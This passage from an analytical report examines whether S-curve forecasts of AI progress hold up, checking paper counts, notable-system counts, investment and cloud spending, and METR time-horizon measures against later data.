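One of Modis's own forecasts shows how these problems combine. In 1988 he fitted a logistic curve to the running total of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987. The curve fit the data excellently and implied that Americans would win fewer and fewer prizes. *Statistical Framework* (Zhang, Golden and Wasil, 2024) reports that it predicted about 235 laureates by the end of 2002. The actual number was 270, 15% above the forecast. Modis himself puts the shortfall at 18% after ten years, despite his correction for the low-ceiling bias.

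He says he was unlucky. With 10% uncertainty per data point, he argues, an 18% error is less than the expected error at 95% confidence, so the forecast did not contradict the natural law behind it. The arithmetic is fair, but it makes the miss look smaller than it was. Most of the 235 prizes had already been awarded when he made the forecast, so the error is much larger as a share of the prizes still to come. The 20% margin also applies to the final ceiling, and Americans kept winning prizes after 2002.

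The choice of a running total probably hurt the forecast more than bad luck did. A ceiling on that total implies that Americans will eventually stop winning Nobel prizes, and nothing about the prize suggests this. Zhang and colleagues recount that Modis later fitted the yearly numbers up to 2009 instead, using equations for two competing groups, Americans and everyone else. He concluded that each would win about half of all future prizes, which means the running total has no ceiling. Jin and colleagues fitted a running total, as Modis did in 1988, so their model implies that notable AI systems will eventually stop appearing.

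It is hard to say what result would count against the theory. In his 1992 book, Modis treats natural growth in competition as fundamental and holds that any deviation must come from how the forecaster used the model. The forecasts assume "natural circumstances", meaning all the kinds of event that occurred during the period of the data. If competitors launched powerful products in that period, the forecaster cannot blame a failed forecast on new ones. But his oil study shows how flexible the idea can be. American oil production followed its curve closely until about 2008, when it had covered 80% of the rise, and then fracking sent it sharply upwards. Modis calls fracking a "mutation" and gives it a separate curve. That may well be the right description, but he could make it only after the old forecast had failed.

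### Plateaus that came late, and some that came

Fracking then provided a second test. From the first 30% of the fracking curve, Modis estimated that fracking output would peak in early 2021. He forecast total American oil production of 4.1 billion barrels in 2020, 2.9 billion in 2025 and 1.3 billion in 2030. The United States produced a record of about 4.8 billion barrels in 2024.

*Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011) fitted a logistic curve to Facebook's user numbers and took the latest figures as evidence of an "imminent ceiling". Percentage growth had slowed, but that did not mean a ceiling was near. Facebook had about 800 million monthly users in late 2011 and passed 3 billion in 2023.

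The blogger Scott Alexander gave more examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026; "sigmoid" means an S-shaped curve). Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that additions of solar power would level off almost at once, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in some countries' birth rates would soon ease, but it continued. His main example is a curve that a Wharton team fitted to AI time horizons, which he thinks the next model released exceeded.

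These cases show that experts can expect a trend to bend for years before it does. They are weaker evidence against logistic fitting, because the solar figures were scenarios built on policy assumptions and the birth-rate projections came from demographers' models rather than a logistic fit to the trend alone. Alexander also chose his cases because the forecasts had failed, so his list can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts succeed.

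Growth sometimes stops when past trends suggest it will continue. Alexander cites the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to jets. Engineers improved each generation until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, a record that still stands. Nobody has had enough economic reason to build a successor. A forecaster before 1976 could have pointed to several successful waves and expected another, but none has come.

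But a narrow measure of progress can reach a ceiling that a broader one passes. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967, but the flight didn't qualify for the airspeed record because the plane launched from beneath a bomber. Processor clock speeds stopped rising rapidly in the mid-2000s, at a few gigahertz, while the total computing power of chips kept growing because designers put more processing units on each one.

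Forecasters who understand the process behind a growth curve can identify its ceiling much earlier than they could from the curve alone. In an epidemic, they can estimate the limit from the number of people who can still be infected, before cases slow. For aircraft, Alexander suggests, an engineer could have worked out roughly where the last type of engine would reach its limit, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. A forecast for AI would need something similar, such as an estimate of how much computing power companies can afford or how much training data exists.

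### Lindy's law

When nobody understands the process well enough to make such an estimate, Alexander proposes falling back on Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, seven years before he wrote. By Lindy's law, it would last about seven more years, and he puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

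The calculation assumes that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. Let a be its present age and T its total lifetime, which is unknown. The fraction already past, a/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than a + s, which means that the fraction is greater than a/(a + s). The probability is

P = 1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s)

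With a = 7 and s = 2, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The calculation assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which long lifetimes are rare but not extremely rare. The general formula is P = 1 − (a/(a + s))^α, and Alexander's figure corresponds to α = 1.

If α = 1, "on average" here refers to the median, since the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years. The mean is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. For the mean to be seven years, α must be 2, which raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

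The starting date makes an even larger difference.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning's breakthrough | 14 | 12.5% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, his "scaling era" | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, a hypothetical recent change of pace | 2 | 50% |

Lindy's law does not determine which of these counts as the same trend, and an "end" can be any change of shape, including an acceleration. The law is compatible with the plateau that Jin and colleagues expect between 2035 and 2040. Starting from 2019, it gives a 56% chance that the trend will have changed by 2035 and a 67% chance by 2040. It does not particularly support a peak in 2024.

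The law assumes that we are observing a trend at a random moment, which is doubtful for AI. Someone who walks past a geyser, in Alexander's example, may have arrived at a random point in its cycle, but people start asking how long a trend will last because it has become impressive or has begun to falter. Alexander presents the law only as a default for people with no model of the process, and admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

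The law also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages. With α = 1, the risk that it ends in a given year is 1/a, or about 14% at seven years and 7% at fourteen. That may be right for a book that has stayed in print for a century, but a trend that needs ever more money, electricity and data can become more fragile as it continues, because each step uses up more of what is left. The airspeed record had been rising for about seventy years when it stopped, and under the law the chance of it ending within two years was only 3%. One such case proves little, since a 3% event should happen now and then. But Alexander also reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect AI companies to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. If they are right, the risk of a slowdown in the next two years is below 22%, and it could rise afterwards, whereas Lindy's law implies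 that it would fall.

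## Have papers and notable systems peaked as forecast?

The number of AI papers has probably exceeded Jin and colleagues' forecast. Their forecast for notable AI systems remains untested because the rules of the database it uses have changed. Both forecasts use data through 2023, so counts from later years are a fairer test than the goodness-of-fit scores.

### The forecast for AI papers

To check their three-wave curve, Jin and colleagues also counted AI papers on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, usually posted before peer review. They fitted a single logistic curve to the running total for 2008 to 2023, and a separate one to each of eight subjects. The most papers such a curve allows in one year is its ceiling divided by four times its width, which for the total is 388,933/(4 × 3.09), or about 31,500.

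| Subject | Ceiling | Midpoint | Most papers in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 388,933 | 2024.9 | 31,500 |
| Computer vision | 82,496 | 2022.0 | 9,010 |
| Machine learning | 54,108 | 2025.3 | 6,320 |
| Computation and language | 34,420 | 2022.2 | 4,040 |
| Robotics | 33,003 | 2025.1 | 3,290 |
| Human-computer interaction | 21,524 | 2027.0 | 1,750 |
| Software engineering | 20,282 | 2024.8 | 1,350 |
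| Cryptography and security | 19,133 | 2022.7 | 1,390 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 9,434 | 2018.9 | 766 |

Jin and colleagues treat the 2024.9 midpoint for papers as confirmation of the 2024.5 midpoint they found for notable systems. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the nine midpoints fall within four years of the last data point, which may partly reflect when the data end. The subject curves also disagree with the curve for the total about future growth. In 2023 they add up to about 124,000 papers, or 90% of the total's 137,000, but their ceilings add up to only 274,000. They therefore leave room for about 151,000 more papers after 2023, while the curve for the total leaves room for 252,000.

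### Papers since 2023

Authors submit each arXiv paper to one main category and can cross-list it in others. arXiv's yearly figures for computer science count main submissions and cross-lists separately. The table compares these figures, from *Article statistics for 2020*, *Article statistics for 2022* and *Article statistics for 2025*, with the number of AI papers that the fitted curve gives for each year.

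| Year | AI papers on the fitted curve | Computer science papers | Cross-lists from other fields | Curve as % of computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16,000 | 59,288 | 12,154 | 27 |
| 2022 | 23,600 | 70,084 | 11,907 | 34 |
| 2025 | 31,300 | 136,823 | 15,395 | 23 |

The levels of the two series cannot be meaningfully compared, because computer science includes much work unrelated to AI, and Jin and colleagues do not explain how they selected their papers or whether they included cross-lists. The growth rates are still informative. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of computer science papers rose by 95%, or 86% with cross-lists included, while the fitted curve rises by 32%.

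The forecast is right only if AI's share of computer science papers fell from about 34% to 23% in three years, after rising in the previous two. That would be strange, because language models were spreading into almost every branch of the field at the time. If the share stayed at 34%, there were about 46,000 AI papers in 2025, nearly 50% more than the curve predicts for that year and well above its maximum for any year.

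Growth also sped up after the data ended. The number of computer science papers grew by about 9% a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 25% a year from 2022 to 2025. Percentage growth on a logistic curve can only fall, so if AI papers grew the same way, a single S-curve does not describe them.

The monthly figures support the same conclusion. *Authors and titles for September 2024* lists 10,517 computer science entries. September 2025 had 12,840 papers and 1,421 cross-lists. The increase is 22% if the 2024 list excludes cross-lists and 36% if it includes them, while the curve for AI papers rises by 5% between 2024 and 2025. *Authors and titles for January 2026* has 10,471 entries, which is 24% more than in January 2025 if the list excludes cross-lists and 9% more if it includes them.

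Submissions fell from 13,732 in October 2025 to 10,905 in December, but this looks seasonal, since the drop over the same months of 2022 was steeper.

Counts closer to AI are less reliable. *The Pulse of AI Research*, a personal data project, collected 105,983 papers from four AI and machine learning categories between January 2025 and March 2026. That is about 85,000 a year, almost three times the fitted maximum, and the monthly numbers were still rising. But one of the four, arXiv's general AI category, is not among the eight subjects Jin and colleagues list, so some of the gap comes from counting papers outside those subjects.

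The result is less clear for computation and language, the arXiv category where much of the research on language models appears. On the fitted curve, the category adds about 4,000 papers in 2023, 3,700 in 2024 and 3,100 in 2025. arXiv's *Authors and titles for 2025* has 23,690 entries for the category, nearly eight times as many as the curve. The list probably includes papers cross-listed from other categories, but these would have to make up 87% of it for the rest to match the curve.

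Most of that gap must arise because the two series count different things. *Authors and titles for cs.CL in Feb 2024* lists 2,112 entries in the same category for that month alone, more than half the curve's figure for the whole year. Research cannot have grown that much in the two months after the data ended, so Jin and colleagues must have used a far narrower selection. The 2025 list averages 1,974 entries a month, slightly fewer than in February 2024. A comparison with one month is weak evidence, since conference deadlines make some months unusually busy. Even so, these figures do not show the category growing after early 2024, and they are compatible with a peak much higher than the fitted one. The evidence against the forecast is therefore stronger for AI research as a whole than for language research.

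### Notable AI systems

The three-wave curve forecasts about 95 new notable systems a year from 2024 to 2026. The alternative curve with twice the ceiling, which fits the record up to 2023 almost as well, forecasts about 116, 129 and 140. The two forecasts differ by about 100 systems over the three years. To tell the curves apart, the error in the actual count would have to be well below 100, and changes in Epoch AI's selection rules could easily shift the total by that much.

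According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the full database includes models that don't qualify as notable, such as those Epoch AI's researchers came across while studying AI for biology. Malik, in *70 Years of AI*, found 944 models from 2024 in the database, more than from 1950 to 2018 combined and about ten times the forecast. Because this figure covers every model, it can't replace a count of notable systems.

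Around the time of the fit, Epoch AI used different rules for deciding which systems count as notable than the ones it described in June 2026.

| Criterion | Around 2024 | June 2026 | Likely effect on the latest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 | Lowers the count, because new papers have had little time to collect citations |
| Training cost | None | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is greater | Raises the count, because few older models cost so much |
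| Use | "Significant use" | Over 1 million monthly users | Unclear |
| Staff discretion | Not a separate criterion | Any model that staff judge equally notable | Either direction |

Even the current citation rule is uncertain, since Epoch AI's main data page still gives the old threshold of 1,000. The April 2024 edition of Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* notes that the compilers also relied partly on subjective judgement for systems since 2020, because they had less information about the impact of recent work.

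The training cost a model needs to qualify rises with the highest cost in the database. Malik puts that highest cost at $388 million, and 1% of it is $3.9 million, so a new model has to cost almost four times the fixed minimum to qualify on cost alone. If a company spent $2 billion on one training run, the threshold would rise to $20 million. The number of models that qualify this way could then fall simply because the most expensive model cost more.

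Reporting delays can only lower the latest counts, and Our World in Data marks its 2026 figures as incomplete, so one would expect a dip in the latest year whether or not the wave had peaked. A sound test would apply the fitted series' rules to 2024, 2025 and 2026, after allowing time for late entries. The size of the full database is not a substitute for this test, nor is a series built on the new rules.

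### Activity and capability

Even a perfect count would measure how much work people do in AI, and the singularity argument concerns what the resulting systems can do. The two are connected through the average advance that each new system brings. If n is the number of new systems in a year and q is the average gain in capability per system, capability rises by

n × q

Capability growth depends on both the number of notable systems per year (n) and the average gain per system (q), so a fall in n slows growth only if q doesn't rise enough to offset it. On the three-wave curve, n falls from about 96 a year to 66 by 2030. Capability would still grow at the same pace if q rose by about 6% a year. Likewise, doubling n would not speed up growth if q halved. Jin and colleagues do not estimate q, so their forecast of a plateau in systems does not by itself imply a plateau in capability.

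There is good reason to expect the number of papers to rise without much progress behind it. engrXiv (2025), an archive for engineering papers, reported many submissions that sounded technical but made little sense, and its moderators declined about half of what they received. They described the problem in terms of AI-generated images. The declined papers never entered the archive's count, so such counts depend on how much screening moderators are willing to do.

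arXiv has moderators as well, and its figures do not reveal how many accepted papers owe their existence to AI writing tools. Suppose that AI's share of computer science papers did stay at 34%. Then about a third of the AI papers in 2025 would have to be extra papers of this kind for the underlying research to match the fitted curve. That is a large share, though not an impossible one. Researchers who use the tools to write up real results faster would also raise the count, without any change in what they discover.

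Counts can also fall while capability grows. The curve that Jin and colleagues fitted to academic systems peaks at 14 a year in about 2017 and falls to about 11 by 2023. GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared during that decline. Universities had lost the lead to companies that could pay for larger models, more than they had run out of ideas. A forecaster who looked only at the academic series would have concluded that the field had peaked.

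Something similar could happen to the whole count. In 2015 the best systems for translation, image recognition and speech were separate entries. A general model that holds the record in ten tasks counts as one, so the count can shrink as systems become more versatile. Epoch AI also prefers to list only the version of a model family that used the most computing power, which stops near-copies from inflating the total but can hide improvements made between versions. Finally, the database only includes models with reliable documentation. If the work becomes concentrated in a few companies that publish less, fewer systems will qualify, however capable they are.

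## Does investment in AI rise and fall in the same waves?

Investment in AI follows the same waves only loosely. It has boomed and slumped with the field's reputation, but often not at the same time as the technical work. Nobody seems to have published a multi-wave fit to AI investment. The closest substitute is a two-wave fit to patents, which puts deep learning's fastest growth in July 2024, within weeks of Jin and colleagues' date. But spending on data centres grew faster in 2026 than in 2025.

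### A two-wave fit to patents

Rusek, Kleszcz and Cabellos-Aparicio (2022), in *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents*, searched a patent database for AI inventions with applicants in the European Union, including the United Kingdom. They found 10,759 patent families (a family is all the patents that protect one invention) from 1990 to September 2021. A single logistic curve fitted badly, so they used the sum of two:

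Λ(t) = A · [ p / (1 + exp(−(t − M₁)/W₁)) + (1 − p) / (1 + exp(−(t − M₂)/W₂)) ]

Λ is the expected number of patents by date t, A is the waves' combined ceiling, and p is the first wave's share of that ceiling. Rusek and colleagues treated each publication as a random event whose probability depends on the slope of the curve, and looked for parameters that made the actual dates likely. This avoids the correlated errors that arise when a curve is fitted to running totals by least squares.

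| Wave | Ceiling (patents) | Midpoint | Width (years) | Peak speed (patents a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | 6,200 | February 2015 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Deep learning | 44,100 | July 2024 | 1.8 | 16.6 |

They named the waves by their timing, since the second took off after 2012, and did not sort the patents by method.

The match with Jin and colleagues' midpoint is weaker evidence than it seems, even though the two groups used different data. The patent curve rests on publications up to September 2020, when the deep learning wave had reached only 11% of its fitted ceiling. That is far too early to pin down a ceiling, yet the paper reports a standard deviation of about 1% for the combined ceiling and 24 days for the midpoint. These figures are probably so small because Rusek and colleagues, to save computing time, used an approximation that treats the parameters as independent. It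 ignores the trade-off between ceiling and midpoint in early data, which makes both estimates look much more certain than they are.

Patent offices also usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so a peak in July 2024 would reflect inventions from about the start of 2023. If the curve is right, deep learning patents should fall from almost 17 a day in 2024 to about 2 a day by mid-2030, and anyone can check this by repeating the search.

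*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) also uses three logistic waves, but they describe how a single firm adopts AI and do not model investment. Their midpoints range from 18 months for basic machine learning to 60 months for autonomous systems.

### What a fit to investment would need

A forecaster would first need a consistent, inflation-adjusted record of yearly AI spending since the 1950s. The early money came mostly from government grants, spending in the 1980s included corporate projects and special hardware, and most of today's money goes into data centres. Adding these together requires a definition of AI spending that works for all three periods.

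S-curves are also an awkward model for AI funding. Yearly spending has fallen twice, but a sum of S-curves only rises. Fitting the curves to total spending to date could reproduce the slumps, but it would imply that yearly spending eventually falls toward zero.

Another problem is that the waves differ greatly in scale. Strategic Computing, an American military programme of the 1980s, spent about $1 billion in ten years, or a little under $3 billion at today's prices. The four largest cloud companies together now spend that much on buildings and equipment in little more than a day. The first two waves would therefore barely affect an ordinary least-squares fit. Fitting the logarithm of spending would give them more weight, but it would also magnify the errors in the oldest and worst records.

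### Funding in the first two waves

The surviving funding figures for the first wave are small. In 1963 DARPA, then called ARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included its AI group, and funding continued at about $3 million a year into the 1970s.

Governments mostly cut AI funding after the results had disappointed them. In 1966 an American committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government largely stopped paying for it after spending some $20 million. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI had failed to deliver what was promised and that its methods broke down on problems of realistic size. British support then shrank to a few universities. In 1974, by the usual account, DARPA cancelled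 a speech-recognition grant of $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University because it was disappointed with the results.

Congress had already made open-ended AI work harder to fund, whatever its results. In 1969 it required defence research to have a direct military purpose.

Money returned after a commercial success. From 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was reportedly saving $40 million a year. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers that reasoned with logic. The project spent a little under ¥57 billion, or roughly $320 million to $400 million depending on the exchange rate, though early reports put the budget as high as $850 million. Fear of Japanese competition helped start Britain's £350 million Alvey programme and Strategic Computing, both in 1983. By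 1985 companies were spending about $1 billion a year on AI.

The second slump began in the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Sales were about half a billion dollars a year but collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. At about the same time, DARPA's new head of computing research, Jack Schwartz, who regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming, cut AI funding heavily. Japan kept paying for the Fifth Generation until its planned end in 1992, and for two more years of follow-up work.

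Funding fell after technical disappointment in the 1970s, but the order was less clear in the 1980s. Cheaper hardware drove the Lisp-machine makers out of business before many customers had given up on expert systems, while government programmes followed separate schedules.

Technical progress continued through the second slump. Neural networks learned to read handwritten digits in 1989, and long short-term memory networks appeared in 1997. The second wave that Jin and colleagues fitted grew fastest in 1993, when funding was near its low point. A forecaster who used investment to date the technical waves would have missed much of the work that led to deep learning.

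### Spending by the cloud companies

Most of today's AI investment is capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. According to the *Financial Times*, the four spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, after first-quarter results, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) updates the planned figure to the end of October, and its data also imply spending of about $250 billion in 2024.

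| Year | Capital spending | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | | |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $160 billion | 64% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | $310–330 billion | 76–80% |

Percentage growth rose, so a single logistic curve does not describe these years. Third-quarter spending alone exceeded $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and depend on how leased equipment is counted. An article on a German investor site, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, reports about $203 billion for the same quarter, which it says was more than double the previous year's figure.

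The October guidance hardly changed the total for 2026. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because capacity from other suppliers was delayed, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

The companies speak of significant further increases in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be a rise of about $270 billion, less than the rise in 2026, so spending could reach $1 trillion after passing the midpoint of its S-curve. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, which would put the midpoint later if it covers the same companies. Colette Kress of Nvidia has forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest,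 but Nvidia has an interest in high spending because it sells them chips.

The four companies are finding the spending harder to finance. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year before. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. According to LaC News24, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

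### Revenue and private investment

AI laboratories mostly rent their computers, so their spending becomes revenue for the cloud companies. Adding the two would count the same money twice.

Anthropic's figures are the best documented because it published them before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that Anthropic's growth slowed from over 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Two quarters are too few to identify the midpoint of an S-curve, and revenue kept growing after the third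 quarter. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* puts annualised revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier.

OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. A person who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. Reports in September gave annualised revenue of almost $70 billion, but *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) says the figure later became $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by combining current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, so the figure is not simply the latest quarter multiplied by four.

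By this measure, OpenAI stopped growing in the autumn. It ended November at about $50 billion, the same as in September and roughly 20% below its target. Both Landymore and NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* link the shortfall to the weak reception of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2. This is a sign of slowing demand at one of the two leading laboratories, but the figures come from unnamed sources and cover only two months. Customers may also have moved to Anthropic, whose revenue rose in October.

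Private investment in AI has already fallen once during the deep learning wave. According to Stanford University's AI Index, it was $91.9 billion in 2022, about 27% less than in 2021. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and GPT-4 a few months later. Investment rose strongly in 2024, so the 2022 fall did not mark the end of the wave.

The sums are now far larger. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. Anthropic also sold another $26 billion of shares privately to investors that included Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft. These companies sell chips or computing to AI laboratories, so part of the money they invest comes back to them as sales, which can make demand look stronger than it is.

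### Perez's account of booms and crashes

A fall in investment need not end a technical wave. The economist Carlota Perez explains why in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), which describes five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting about half a century and divided into two periods. In the first, installation, investors pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure. Share prices stop reflecting earnings, and a crash follows. After a difficult interval in which governments and businesses adapt, the technology spreads through the economy in the second period, deployment. Established producers lead this period, and profits depend more on use of the technology than on speculation.

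British railways are one of her examples. Shares peaked in 1845 and then collapsed, ruining many investors, but companies kept building lines. The network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Similarly, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while the number of internet users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005. A crash lowers the price of existing equipment, and people still know how to use it after the companies that fail are gone.

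Late 2026 has some features of Perez's installation period. Investors had begun to doubt the "debt-fuelled AI investment boom", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* calls it, and share prices fell sharply in October. But Perez sees AI as part of the information revolution that began in 1971, rather than as a revolution of its own. By her dating, the crash of 2000 already fills the place in the sequence that people now want to give to an AI crash.

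AI computers also have much shorter lives than railway lines, which lasted for generations, and this weakens the comparison between the two booms. About 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years, and the rest went on data centres. If a crash stopped new building for six years, most of today's AI computers would be worn out or obsolete by the end.

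A technology does not always come into wide use after an investment crash. When the Lisp-machine market collapsed, nobody found a large new use for the unsold machines, and expert systems never regained their position. Whether a wave survives a crash seems to depend on whether people still want the technology once it is cheap. Deep learning is in a stronger position than expert systems were, because customers already pay tens of billions of dollars a year for it, though some prices may be too low to cover the costs.

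### The size of the economy as a limit

Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy for ever, because it would eventually exceed everything the economy produces. Let s₀ be its present share of world output, s the highest share it can reach, g its yearly growth and y the growth of the economy. The number of years until it reaches the limit is

n = ln(s/s₀) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + y))

The four companies plan to spend $730 billion, or 0.61% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year and grows by about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. If their spending keeps growing at the current 78% a year, it will reach 5% of world output in about four years (ln(5/0.61)/ln(1.78/1.05)).

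| Growth in spending | Reaches 2% of world output | Reaches 5% | Reaches 10% | Equals world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% a year | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 40% a year | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 | 2044 |
| 20% a year | 2035 | 2042 | 2047 | 2064 |

All investment, from houses to power stations, takes about a quarter of world output. AI investment equal to 5% of world output would be a fifth of that. Single countries have reached such a share, but only briefly, as when British railway investment rose to about 7% of national income in 1847. AI investment therefore probably cannot keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030.

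If spending follows a logistic curve, this limit implies a rough midpoint, when yearly spending grows fastest in dollar terms. If spending is now L and is growing at a continuous rate k toward a ceiling A, the curve's width is W = (1 − L/A)/k and its midpoint is W · ln(A/L − 1) years from now. Growth of 78% a year means k is ln 1.78, or 0.58. With a ceiling at 2% of today's world output, or $2.4 trillion a year, the midpoint would come in 2027. At 5% it would come in 2029, and at 10% in late 2030. Because growth is so fast, a fivefold difference in the ceiling moves the midpoint by only three and a half years.

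These dates depend on spending following an S-curve. Investment could instead overshoot and fall, as it did in both earlier waves, or investors could stop well below 2%. The economic limit means that growth in spending has to slow, but not that it will slow smoothly or that the technology will stop improving when it does.

Revenue could push the limit back. Companies can earn back a year's capital spending over several years. If all four divided their spending as Alphabet does, and buildings lasted 20 years, $730 billion of investment would cost about $92 billion a year in lost value, not counting electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic's sales have also been rising faster than its computing bill. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in about $2.08 for each dollar of computing costs in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 70 cents two quarters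 earlier.

However, these costs accumulate each year, and some are already fixed. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them. Its customers' budgets are also part of the economy, so revenue can raise AI's share of it but cannot remove the limit. Only faster economic growth could do that, and AI would have to cause far more of it than it has so far.

Cheaper computing can also extend the rise, because the economy limits how much money is spent, not how much computing it buys. Suppose a dollar buys 35% more computing each year. With spending up 78%, the computing bought each year grows 2.4-fold. If spending then stopped growing, companies would still buy 35% more computing each year, or about 20 times as much after a decade. Growth would slow abruptly, but the amount of computing bought each year would not plateau until chips stopped getting cheaper.

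## Has measured capability passed the midpoint of its curve?

Measured capability had probably not passed its midpoint by June 2025, the date in the best-known estimate. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025. AI models released since then have gone well beyond what that curve allows. A second statistical model by Ge and colleagues puts the midpoint in June 2026, and there is still little evidence to test that date.

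### How METR measures a time horizon

The data come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking a shell script out of four file names, takes a person 3 seconds, while speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes about 8 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts became the task's length. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

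For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the probability of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, a model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete 65% of 30-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

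This logistic curve runs over task length, not time, so its shape doesn't show whether progress is slowing. The horizon is also not the time an AI agent spends working, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

How long a task takes a human depends heavily on who does it. On some of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. A two-hour horizon therefore covers roughly the work that a competent newcomer to the code could do in two hours.

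### Why METR fitted an exponential

Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to horizon against release date. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4 times a year. If that growth continued, a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about mid-2029.

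The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve because, according to its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, growth shows no sign of slowing, so small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The same problem affects counts of AI systems. According to Ge and colleagues, an appendix to the 2025 paper does consider a sigmoid and puts its inflection point far in the future.

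### The case for a midpoint in 2025

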